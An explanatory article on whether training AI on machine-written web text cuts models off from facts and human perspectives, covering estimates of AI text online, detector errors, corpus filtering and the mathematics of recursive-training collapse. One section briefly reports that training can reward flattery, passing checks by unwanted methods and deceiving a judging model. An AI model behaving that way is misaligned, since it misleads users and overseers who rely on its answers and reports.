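# Training AI on machine-written text: whether models still track facts and human perspectives

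## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, from the words so far, which words are likely to come next. Developers train it by collecting books, articles, computer code and a great many web pages, then adjusting the program until its predictions fit that material. Until about 2022, people had written nearly all of it. Since then, a growing share of the text on the web has been machine-written, meaning that a language model generated or substantially rewrote it, and developers still train models on web text. Several researchers have argued that this loop will slowly cut models off from the facts people have observed and the views people hold, because each new model will learn increasingly from other models. Whether that follows depends on how models learn and on what it would mean for a program to track a fact.

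### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The program works through the training corpus, the text it learns from, and at every position it gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty.

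Suppose a corpus contains the phrase "the capital of Australia is" a hundred times, followed by "Canberra" ninety times and "Sydney" ten times. If a model gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average penalty is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.9. The best-scoring model therefore repeats the mistake as often as it appears in the corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining yields a base model whose distribution approximates that of its training text. A distribution here is the set of probabilities with which different texts, words or claims occur. Its tails are the rare content, such as an unusual word, an obscure fact or a view that few people hold.

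The penalty depends only on which token came next, not on whether the sentence is true or who wrote it. That it ignores authorship is the main technical reason for the worry. If a chatbot wrote five of those ten "Sydney" sentences, the best q is still 0.9.

A large model does more than tally phrases, though. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting the worked solution of 347 × 28 requires something like long multiplication, and that good prediction in general requires factual knowledge and logic. It also requires a grasp of who is writing. A base model can continue a politician's speech in one manner and a forum quarrel in another, and the characters it learns to simulate include AI systems, real and fictional. A model could therefore, in principle, learn machine-written text as one more style to use in contexts where it fits, rather than blending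 it evenly into everything it produces. How cleanly models keep such styles apart is an empirical question, and the penalty encourages them to do so only where it helps prediction.

The second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Even a base model can act as an assistant if developers give it a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let it write the assistant's next turn. In post-training, developers also adjust the model on examples, ratings or rewards so that, as Marks and colleagues describe it, helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. They often use machine-written text for this. Text made deliberately for training is called synthetic data. Somebody has usually chosen or checked it, so it raises different questions from text that a web crawler picks up by accident.

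### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. People publish more and more machine-written text on the web.
2. Developers take training text from the web, and much of this machine-written text passes into their corpora.
3. Machine-written text differs from human writing in systematic ways.
4. Over successive generations of models these differences persist or grow, because nothing in the process corrects them.
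5. Therefore later models, which fit their corpora, come to fit patterns that earlier models made.

In each round of the loop, called a generation, developers train a model, the model produces text, and that text helps train the next model. Different companies may make the models in the loop. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) concerns this case, in which models influence one another through shared data without anyone intending it. Patterns peculiar to one company's models may be diluted in the shared data, but patterns common to all models would not be.

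Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Differences could persist in two ways. The first is drift, which is change by chance in sampling. A fact that occurs once in a million documents may not appear in a model's output, and a successor trained only on that output cannot learn it. The second is selection. People repost the answers they like, search engines rank pages, and companies tune models on ratings, so some machine-written text is copied far more than the rest. Developers have several possible ways to correct for these effects. They can keep the older human text and add to it (accumulation) instead of replacing it with each generation's output (replacement). They can use a verifier, which is a person, model or program that accepts or rejects generated text before it enters the next corpus. They can also give the finished model retrieval, so that it looks up documents while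 answering and need not rely on what it learned in training, though this helps only to the extent that the documents are sound.

The argument took its present form in 2023. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image generators that learn from generated images. The same year, Ilia Shumailov and other researchers circulated a paper called *The Curse of Recursion*. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they explained its idea by saying that a model trained on Mozart produces something like Salieri, and asked what the fifth or sixth generation trained on Salieri would sound like. They credited the writer Ted Chiang, who had already compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web and remarked that copies of copies get worse. The comparison holds only if generated data replaces the original data, because otherwise later models can still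 train on the originals.

Most later writers cite the version of the argument that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set, so that later models "mis-perceive reality". In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Their claim concerns "indiscriminate" use of generated text and is conditional: if developers of most future models also scrape the web, those models will train on their predecessors' output. Other authors use "model collapse" for anything from a small but measurable loss of quality to total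 failure, so readers need to check which meaning a writer intends.

Wider discussion tends to omit these conditions. In *How Generative Models Are Ruining Themselves*, an opinion piece in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, Aoun argues that generative models' depictions of reality contain glitches from inherited content. Aoun does address selection, noting that people's reposts and endorsements of machine-written content also go into future training sets. But the proposed remedy is restraint and expert checking by those who publish, which implies that correction is possible.

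### The Narcissus Hypothesis

Cadei and Internò (2025) argue in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* that repeated training not only thins out rare content but also pushes models towards what psychologists call social desirability bias, the tendency to present oneself in ways that win approval. The name comes from Ovid, with the model as Narcissus, absorbed in his reflection in the corpus, and humanity as Echo, who can only repeat what he says.

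They begin with an equation for the corpus available at generation t. With letters in place of their pictorial symbols, it reads:

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ ∪ G(Wₜ; Hₜ) ∪ G(Wₜ; Hₜ ⊕ fₜ₋₁)

Here Cₜ is the corpus, W is the state of the world, H is the people alive at the time, and f is the latest model. G is the process of observing the world and writing down the result, ∪ joins bodies of text, and ⊕ means people and a model working together. So the new corpus is the old corpus, plus what people have newly observed and recorded by themselves, plus what people and models have produced together. The first corpus, C₀, contains only human observation.

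The argument then rests on two assumptions about growth. The first is that each generation adds about the same amount of new human observation (the ratio of successive amounts is close to 1), so the total grows arithmetically. The second is that the amount of new human-and-AI text multiplies with each generation (the ratio is well above 1), so the total grows geometrically. Cadei and Internò measure neither rate. They support the first assumption by saying they see no reason to expect people to collect data much faster than before. They support the second by pointing to the low cost of generating text and citing a 2022 report from Gartner, a market-research firm.

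Suppose a corpus starts with 100 units of human text and people add 10 more each generation. Human-and-AI text adds 1 unit in the first generation, and the amount added doubles each generation after that. After eight generations, the corpus contains 180 units of human text and 255 of human-and-AI text. After ten, the human share has fallen to about 16 per cent. If additions of human-and-AI text instead levelled off at 20 units per generation, the human share would settle near a third. The prediction that human-and-AI text will come to dominate therefore depends on growth that never levels off. It also depends on developers taking the available text roughly as it comes, and Cadei and Internò say they are describing what happens without further control.

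Cadei and Internò move from dominance to a claim about knowledge, which builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal reasoning. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are noticing associations, predicting the effects of actions, and working out what would have happened if things had been different. They add a rung beneath these, the Rung of Illusion, for a model that "answers the right questions, but on the wrong planet". Such a model reasons fluently, perhaps even about actions and counterfactuals, but over data that biased models have altered.

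The equation alone does not show that models will lose track of the real world. Its last term, for text that people and AI produce together, contains Wₜ, the state of the world, as does the term for unaided human observation. For example, if a nurse dictates notes and an AI assistant tidies the prose, the text is still about a patient. The conclusion also requires the assumption that the model's contribution distorts such text in a consistent direction and without correction, which repeats the fourth premise. The paper's own evidence is a rise over time in the personality-test scores of 31 models, and the paper acknowledges that its hypothesis remains conceptual.

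### What it is to track a fact

One usable test for whether a model is "losing touch with reality" comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. A clock stopped at noon is right at noon, but it would also show noon at three o'clock. The test can be applied to a model without assuming that it has beliefs. An output tracks a fact if the output would have been different had the fact been different.

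Machine authorship does not by itself stop a model's output from depending on the facts. Suppose a model states that a town closed its bridge in 2019. If the town had kept the bridge open, the local paper would have printed different stories, the corpus would have contained different sentences, and the model would have given a different answer. If a second model learns about the bridge only from the first model's text, its answer still depends on what happened to the bridge. Similarly, historians know the dates of battles from books about books, and no one thinks this alone disconnects their knowledge from the past.

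The link between text and facts breaks when a model fills a gap with a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. There is little reason to think that these answers would have changed if Kalai had been born in spring, and a fourth guess that happened to be right would not have tracked his birthday either. Kalai and colleagues also prove that fitting a distribution leads to errors of this sort even when the corpus contains none, which lends the third premise some support. If someone publishes such a guess and other models copy it, a thousand pages may agree on a birthday without any of them depending on the real date.

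An experimenter can plant an altered fact in a corpus and see whether the model's output changes to match. This tests the later links of the chain but not the first, because nobody can change the fact itself, such as a person's date of birth. The result may also differ between facts, so that a model tracks the capital of Australia while its answers about birthdays are only guesses.

### Two senses of "human-grounded"

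Writers who want models to stay grounded in human data can mean either of two things. They may want a model's output to resemble what people say, in its wording and in how often it makes particular claims. Or they may want the output to rest on what people observed, through a chain of the kind just described that leads back to someone who made the observation. The two are easy to confuse because human writing usually offers both.

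Text can reflect human beliefs without being factually accurate, because people also write falsehoods. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested the language models of the day on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly out of superstition or misconception. They were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are probable given the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 produced a true but unremarkable statement about glass, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models that imitate text better also imitate its mistakes better. The questions might instead have exploited other weaknesses of large models, a possibility that Lin and colleagues tested separately. Those models are long out of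 date, but the mirror answer is still a clear example of text that reflects a human belief and rests on no observation.

Conversely, a weather bulletin that a program writes from thermometer readings doesn't sound like any particular person, but every figure in it depends on the temperature.

This affects how to read the phrase "mis-perceive reality". The later models in Shumailov and colleagues move away from the distribution of the original data, and the language experiment scores them by how well they predict Wikipedia text, which measures resemblance rather than truth. A fall in resemblance may well go with a loss of truth, especially about rare matters, but this has to be shown, because a model that dropped the false beliefs in its corpus and kept the facts would also resemble the corpus less.

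### Three things a model might lose

Variety is the spread of what a model produces, including its rare words and topics. Factual accuracy is the share of its claims that are true. Human perspective is harder to define. It covers the range of people's views and concerns, in roughly the proportions in which people hold them, and expressed as those people would express them.

A model can lose variety but stay accurate, for example by giving only correct answers about the fifty best-known cities, or lose accuracy but stay varied, by inventing a new biography for every name. In image models, where "accuracy" means realism, Alemohammad and colleagues measured quality and diversity separately and concluded that one or the other declines without enough fresh real data in each generation. A model can also lose human perspectives while staying accurate and varied. Its account of a strike might get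 every date and wage right, in varied prose, and leave out how the strikers saw it. A verifier also can't mark what people think of a strike right or wrong, as it can with a sum.

The losses can still be connected. Shumailov and colleagues note that improbable events in the data often matter to marginalised groups, so a model that loses these events may lose some people's perspective first. But evidence for one loss is not necessarily evidence for another. An experiment on word frequencies, for example, does not show whether a model has become less truthful.

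### What "alignment" means in this argument

People sometimes express this worry by saying that future models will be "aligned" to machines instead of to humanity. Aligning an AI system usually means trying to give it good aims. Here, "aligned" refers only to what training in effect fits a model to, whatever anyone intended.

*Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sorts the stages of training by what they reward. Pretraining rewards imitation of the corpus, so a model picks up human vices along with everything else. Training on human ratings rewards approval, which can produce flattery. Training against an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for code, rewards passing, even by methods nobody wanted. When a second model does the judging, training rewards whatever that model rates highly, including successful deception. Machine patterns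 can therefore shape a model even if its corpus contains no machine-written web pages. An automatic checker, however, can provide a signal that does not depend on human or machine prose.

Having good values is separate from tracking the facts. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, explains good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them. It lists harmful values and limited knowledge of the world as different sources of unsafe behaviour. A malicious assistant could therefore have the facts right, and a well-meaning one could give bad advice because its picture of the world no longer matched them.

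The two questions overlap at one point. Anthropic describes its model in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, which it bases on the role of human text in training. If machine-written text changed what such words convey to a model, instructions that use them might no longer have the intended effect.

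## How much machine-written text is on the web and in training data

The argument starts from a claim about how much text AI writes, which in its strongest form is that AI now writes most of the web. Four research groups published estimates in 2026, with headline figures from a tenth to a half. The estimates differ largely because the groups counted different things. None of the groups examined a training corpus, and the way developers turn web pages into a corpus can raise or lower the share of machine-written text.

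### Four estimates

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, took the largest sample, with 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web made between January 2019 and August 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies public web pages into an open archive. The researchers ran the text through detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing, and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

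Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and one of the same detectors for the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. They took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots and reported the share that the detector flagged, without correction. The share was 10 per cent for July 2026, and 35 per cent among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

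For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published web pages month by month from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites. They ran an AI-text detector on the longest paragraph in the earliest copy of each page. By mid-2025, the detector classed roughly 35 per cent of newly published English-language sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

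The highest figure comes from the marketing company Graphite, which sampled 55,400 English-language articles and averaged the results of three AI detectors for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026). It estimated that AI had written most of the text in 49.9 per cent of the articles from the first quarter of 2026. The share reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent within two years, and it has stayed near half since early 2025.

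| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | Detector output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | Corrected | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Generated or edited | Raw | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after November 2022 | Generated or edited | Raw | 35% |
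| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | Raw | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly generated | Raw, average of three | 50% |

### Why the figures differ

Old pages stay online, and hardly anyone used a language model to write them. Suppose three in ten pages in a snapshot date from after ChatGPT's release, and AI wrote or edited 35 per cent of those. That makes 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 per cent, of all pages. This is roughly how one research team can report both 10 and 35 per cent for the same month. The higher figure is less reliable because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date in their code and, according to the Pew Research Center methodology notes, these are not a random subset.

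The plateau Graphite found in the AI-written share of new articles does not contradict the growth that Visokay and colleagues report, because the share among all pages can keep rising for years as new pages are added. The plateau is harder to reconcile with growth that has nearly doubled in speed. Perhaps AI writing spread early among articles and later to other kinds of page. Graphite's sample contains only pages whose code labels them as articles, a format marketers produce in bulk, and Graphite suggests that the plateau set in because practitioners found that AI-written articles do poorly in search results.

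Accounting for language widens the disagreement between the two Common Crawl studies. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33 per cent of English-only pages contain AI text, compared with 20 per cent of pages that mix English with another language and 17 per cent of pages with no English. A study confined to English should therefore find more than 24 per cent. Their estimates average about 28 per cent across all pages with some English, nearly three times Bestvater and colleagues' figure.

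Part of this gap comes from how the two teams prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues dropped any page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and bare menus. This removed about 42 per cent of the archive. They calculate that without this step the same detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 per cent of English pages. They say this range brackets the Pew figure, but Pew's 10 per cent is below it, so some of the difference remains unexplained. The teams also used different methods to choose the detector score, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a text counts as AI writing, and this may contribute to the gap.

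The studies also differ in how they count edited text. Graphite counts an article only if AI produced most of it, while the others include pages that a person wrote and a model then reworked. In Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the computer scientist Stefano Soatto calls the relation between human and AI writing "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". Edited text is important to the argument about losing touch with reality because an edited page can still rest on what its author observed. All these shares count pages that bear a model's style, and there are more of those than pages based on nobody's observation. Dolezal and colleagues had people check claims from their sample and found no significant rise in factual errors as the share of AI text grew.

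A rising share of machine-written text doesn't mean that people are writing less, because machines can add text to the web while people write as much as before. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries about the amount people write and asks what will fuel future models if people stop creating knowledge that is independent of them. None of the four studies measures how much of that knowledge people still publish.

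### How detectors err

A detector can flag a page that a person wrote (a false positive) or fail to flag one that a machine wrote (a miss). False positives raise the raw share of pages flagged as machine-written, and misses lower it. Which effect is larger depends on how much machine-written text there is.

A detector might wrongly flag 5 per cent of human pages and catch 70 per cent of machine-written ones. If 20 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, it flags 14 of those and 49 of the other 980, a total of 6.3 per cent, about three times the true 2 per cent. If 200 are machine-written, it flags 140 of them and 40 of the rest, and the total of 18 per cent happens to be close to the true 20. If 500 are machine-written, it flags 350 of them and 25 of the rest, a total of 37.5 per cent when the true share is 50. Raw output from such a detector would overstate the share of machine-written text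 in the early years, understate it in the later ones and make growth look slower than it was.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the bias. If r is the raw share, f the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags, and s the share of machine-written pages that it catches, then the true share p is:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

With r = 0.375, f = 0.05 and s = 0.70, this gives 0.5, as it should. But f and s are hard to estimate. Visokay and colleagues estimate f from the 30 snapshots made before 2022, when capable models had written almost nothing on the web, so almost every flag had to be false. They had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1 per cent of human writing in a collection of test texts, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of the old web pages in English and 28.5 per cent of those mixing English with another language. The false flags cluster by site, which suggests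 that page templates trigger them. As a check, the researchers ran a newer commercial detector from the same company on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

To estimate s, they needed texts known to be machine-written. Open Pangram detected about 72 per cent of wholly generated texts in English, but only 36 per cent of generated texts in other languages. If we apply the 72 per cent detection rate to Bestvater and colleagues' result, along with the false-positive rate of roughly 1 per cent from their own early samples, a raw 10 per cent becomes about 13. Bestvater and colleagues used a different cut-off, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that undetected machine-written text explains a small part of the gap between the two studies.

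A harder problem is that nobody can measure the false-positive rate, f, on pages from after 2022 as Visokay and colleagues did on older ones, because nobody knows which recent pages are human. If a detector flags more pages each year, machine-written text may be spreading, or the detector may be mistaking more human writing for AI, perhaps because people have picked up chatbots' phrases. Visokay and colleagues assume that each detector's error rates changed only once, at the start of 2022. In the 15 versions of their model that make this assumption and let the share of AI text change over time, the estimate for August 2026 stays between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent. Allowing no change at all gives 27.7 per cent, but that version fits the data much worse. In a pilot on a smaller sample, they let the false-positive rate keep drifting. The estimate fell to between 9 and 22 per cent, depending on how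 fast the rate could drift, and the data could not distinguish this version from the published one. The stated range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent is therefore far too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty, and it is safer to say that the share is around a fifth and rising.

The four studies are also less independent than they seem, because they all use detectors from one company, Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, a different type of detector, but it was nearly uninformative on real web pages. Graphite's other two detectors, from GPTZero and Copyleaks, offer better support because both showed a similar trend and each wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. However, to measure how often the detectors missed machine-written text, Graphite used only articles written entirely by current models, not drafts that a person had revised.

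### Where the machine-written pages are

Machine-written text is more common on less prominent websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which gives a site a high score when many well-linked sites link to it. In August 2026, AI text appeared on an estimated 11.6 per cent of pages from the several hundred highest-ranked sites, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The figure was 27.5 per cent for the lowest-ranked 90 per cent of sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. The study divided sites into six tiers, and the lowest two, with about 70 per cent of all pages, account for nearly four-fifths of the increase in AI text since the end of 2021.

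The estimates also vary by type of institution, from 29.5 per cent for .com addresses and 14.6 per cent for .org to about 6 per cent for the .edu and .gov addresses of American universities and government bodies. Adjusting for language, page length and links narrows these gaps only a little. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles in American newspapers from the summer of 2025, in which about 9 per cent showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

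Machine-written text doesn't dominate the web as a whole, and it is least common on the sites that people link to most. But it makes up about half of new English-language articles.

### From crawl to corpus

A web page passes through several steps before a model trains on it, and each can change the share of machine-written text.

Developers first extract the main text and remove duplicates. If a thousand sites repost one article, the corpus keeps one copy or a few. Removing duplicates does little to reduce the number of chatbot-written pages that cover the same subject in different words.

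Pages then go through quality filters. A common type scores each page by how closely it resembles trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or by how easily a small language model can predict it. A lot of machine-written text is spam, which scores badly. But language models usually produce fluent, predictable text, which these filters reward. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias in LASER, a program that researchers use to find matching sentences in different languages on the web. In all seven language pairs tested, LASER rated machine translations as closer to the original than human translations were.

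A filter's effect on the share of machine-written pages depends on how likely they are to pass compared with human-written ones. If the share before filtering is m, and a machine-written page is k times as likely to pass as a human-written one, the share afterwards is km / (km + 1 − m). A starting share of 24 per cent falls to 14 per cent if machine-written pages are half as likely to pass, and rises to 39 per cent if they are twice as likely.

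Developers then decide how much weight to give each source. Thompson and colleagues note that developers typically repeat high-quality collections such as books and Wikipedia several times. If filtered web pages make up 60 per cent of the final mix and the rest is human writing, the two shares in the example become 8 and 23 per cent. Developers who favour universities, governments and well-linked sites, or who pool snapshots from many years, will also take in less machine-written text than the web average. Axios reports that certain paywalled sites block Common Crawl. People presumably wrote the articles on those sites, so relying on that archive alone would raise the machine-written share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text. Because a model trains on words rather than pages, this would also raise the share, though many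 of the words on an edited page may still be the human author's own.

Dolezal and colleagues write that models trained on current crawls will inevitably be trained on data that is to a large extent AI-generated. They apply a figure for new pages to the whole training corpus, without allowing for older pages or for how developers filter and weight the data. They expect less effect on post-training, because developers mostly create that data deliberately.

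Developers also add machine-written text to pretraining data deliberately, and this may far outweigh what crawlers pick up. Microsoft reported in 2024 that 40 per cent of the pretraining mix for its small model Phi-4 was synthetic data, and that a further 15 per cent was web text rewritten by models. Few developers of leading models are so specific. In 2020 OpenAI published the mix for GPT-3, with 60 per cent from filtered Common Crawl pages and 3 per cent from Wikipedia, which the model went through more than three times. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose how it had built the dataset, and developers of the strongest commercial models have rarely published detailed data mixes since. Even the published mixes do not give the share of machine-written text that came in unnoticed from the web. It is plausible that much of this text reaches training corpora, but that is inferred from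 the web rather than measured in the corpora.

### Small languages

In some languages, machines were producing much of the text on the web before chatbots were widely used. Thompson and colleagues studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2017 and 2020, and grouped the sentences that were translations of one another. A sentence with a translation belonged to a group spanning 4 languages on average in the ten languages with the most text, and 8.6 in the ten with the least. Translation quality, measured automatically, fell steadily as the number of languages in a group rose, as one would expect if programs had produced the translations in bulk. The researchers conclude that machine translation accounts for most of the translated text in the smaller languages, and for a large fraction of all web text in those languages.

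This evidence is indirect, because Thompson and colleagues did not establish the origin of individual pages. Common Crawl may also over-collect translations, since it follows links between language versions of a site. The translation programs of those years were not general-purpose language models, and their output still depended on what some author had written. But machine translation did affect which authors' writing appeared in other languages. Sentences of conversation and opinion made up 22.5 per cent of the English material that existed in only two languages, and 40 per cent of the material in eight or more. When the researchers looked up a sample of the latter, most of it came from low-effort English articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work or tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising money. A model that learns a small language from such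 pages learns from translated English advice articles instead of what that language's speakers write about.

Visokay and colleagues' lower figure for non-English pages doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it pools every language other than English. More than half of the non-English pages they sampled are in languages for which they had no test texts. Their detectors also detect the style of chatbots, and their method counts all web text from before 2022 as human-written, including old machine translations.

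Simple rules can remove the output of common translation plug-ins and leave clean text, but researchers who build collections of translated text told Thompson and colleagues that these rules discard most of what they scrape in small languages.

Attempts to supply more text have sometimes made the problem worse, according to Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026). Volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages told the magazine MIT Technology Review that they estimated 40 to 60 per cent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest body of text online in a language with few speakers, and translation programs learn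 from it, so they can be trained on their own mistakes. Giving Wikipedia extra weight in a corpus may well raise the machine-written share in Inuktitut, although it probably lowers it in English.

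## How repeated imitation loses rare content

Even if a lot of machine-written text reaches training corpora, the argument still depends on its fourth premise, that the differences between this text and human writing persist or grow over generations. Researchers have mostly studied this under replacement, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this setting unlikely in practice and treat it as the worst case. It is still useful to study because no outside text is added that could repair a loss, so researchers can see the effects of imitation alone.

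### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the damage to finite samples, limited model capacity and imperfect training. Any finite sample of text leaves something out by chance. Limited capacity causes errors when the model cannot represent the shape of the data. If the data have two peaks and the model can represent only one, it will assign probability to the valley between them, however much data it gets. By itself, this limitation does harm only in the first generation, because the next model can represent a single peak. Imperfect training can miss the best fit even with plentiful data and a model that could represent it.

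The three can offset or compound one another. A model with more capacity may fit the true distribution better, but it may also fit the random noise in its sample more closely and reproduce it in its output.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, gives an example in which rare words disappeared mostly because the model copied them poorly. Le trained a tiny neural network to write Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* letter by letter, then trained successors on its output. The network misspelled most rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) in the first generation. After six generations, the training text contained only 4 per cent of its original rare words. A model that copied whole words would have lost them much more slowly.

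### Drift

The effect of finite samples is the easiest to calculate. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting what followed the last few words in the corpus. The simplest kind ignores context and draws each word according to its overall share. If a word has share p and the model writes a batch of M words, the chance that the word is missing from the batch is:

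(1 − p)^M

If a word makes up one in a thousand words of the corpus, a batch of 1,000 words will contain it once on average. But each draw misses it with probability 0.999, so all 1,000 draws miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model has a count of zero for the word and gives it no probability. Under full replacement, no later generation can bring it back.

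The process is not biased against the word. The first part of Riis's first theorem shows that the word's expected share in the next generation equals its present share. The word has a 37 per cent chance of being lost, but in the other 63 per cent of cases it occurs 1.58 times on average, so the overall average is still one. The spread of possible outcomes grows with each generation. Each generation adds a variance of p(1 − p)/M, so shares vary more with small batches than with large ones. Population geneticists call this Wright–Fisher drift and use it to describe how rare gene variants disappear from small populations even when they are not harmful.

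If the loop runs long enough, only one word remains as the possible next word in a given context. Seddik and colleagues prove this and show that each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. If a thousand separate loops started from the same corpus, a word with an original share of one in a thousand would end up as the only word in about one loop and vanish from the rest. Its average share across all the loops would still be one in a thousand.

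The loss of variety can be calculated exactly when each model learns its word frequencies from a batch of M words generated by the previous model. On average, the probability that two words drawn at random from the model differ is multiplied by (1 − 1/M) each generation. This is because two random picks from the batch land on the same entry with probability 1/M, and otherwise behave like two independent draws from the previous model.

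The second part of Riis's theorem covers an infinitely large corpus, where there is no sampling noise and an n-gram model fitted to its own output can reproduce that output exactly. Riis shows that all the stable distributions are blends of simple loops, each repeating one fixed sequence of words forever. A blend of many loops can look irregular over long stretches. So without sampling noise, training an n-gram model on its own output pushes it neither towards repetitive text nor back towards human writing.

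Models that use context are likely to lose a three-word phrase before they lose the words in it, because the phrase is rarer than any of those words. After losing a phrase, many n-gram models fall back on shorter contexts, which keeps the text fluent but makes it more generic.

Le tested the drift calculation on models that predict each word from the previous two. The first model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin or of Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each successor learned from an equally large sample of its predecessor's output. After twelve generations, about four in five of the rare words had disappeared. The drift calculation, which was not fitted to the results, predicted the surviving share to within 3 percentage points at every generation. Chance in sampling therefore explains almost all of the vocabulary loss in models that only count words. The sentences also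 deteriorated, and one from the last generation reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept".

### Shrinking variance

The same thing happens when the data are numbers. Suppose that the model is a bell curve (a Gaussian), described by a mean and a variance, and that each generation fits it to n numbers drawn from the previous curve. Maximum-likelihood fitting, the principle behind pretraining as well, picks the curve that gives the sample the highest probability. The variance of that curve is the average squared distance of the n numbers from their own mean. Because the sample's mean sits in the middle of the sample, these distances are a little smaller than the distances from the true mean. The expected variance therefore shrinks by the factor (1 − 1/n) each generation. With n = 100, it has fallen after 100 generations to 0.99^100 of its original value, or about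 37 per cent. (This matches the earlier figure because both are close to 1/e.)

This loss is severe in the tails. Originally, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about one number in 1.4 million lies that far out.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the generations go on. As with the rare word, the average differs from the typical result. The variance shrinks in nearly all runs, but it grows so large in a few that the average stays the same. With n = 100, the median run has about 36 per cent of its original variance left after 100 generations.

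### The *Nature* experiment

To see whether language models behave this way, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta model with only 125 million adjustable numbers that had already been pretrained on a large corpus. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model. They continued for nine generations after the model trained on real text, and ran the whole experiment five times.

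They scored every generation on real Wikipedia text by perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty described earlier. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When each generation trained only on the previous one's output, for five passes through the data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The later models were clearly worse but still far better than the model before fine-tuning, so they had learned part of the task from machine-written text alone.

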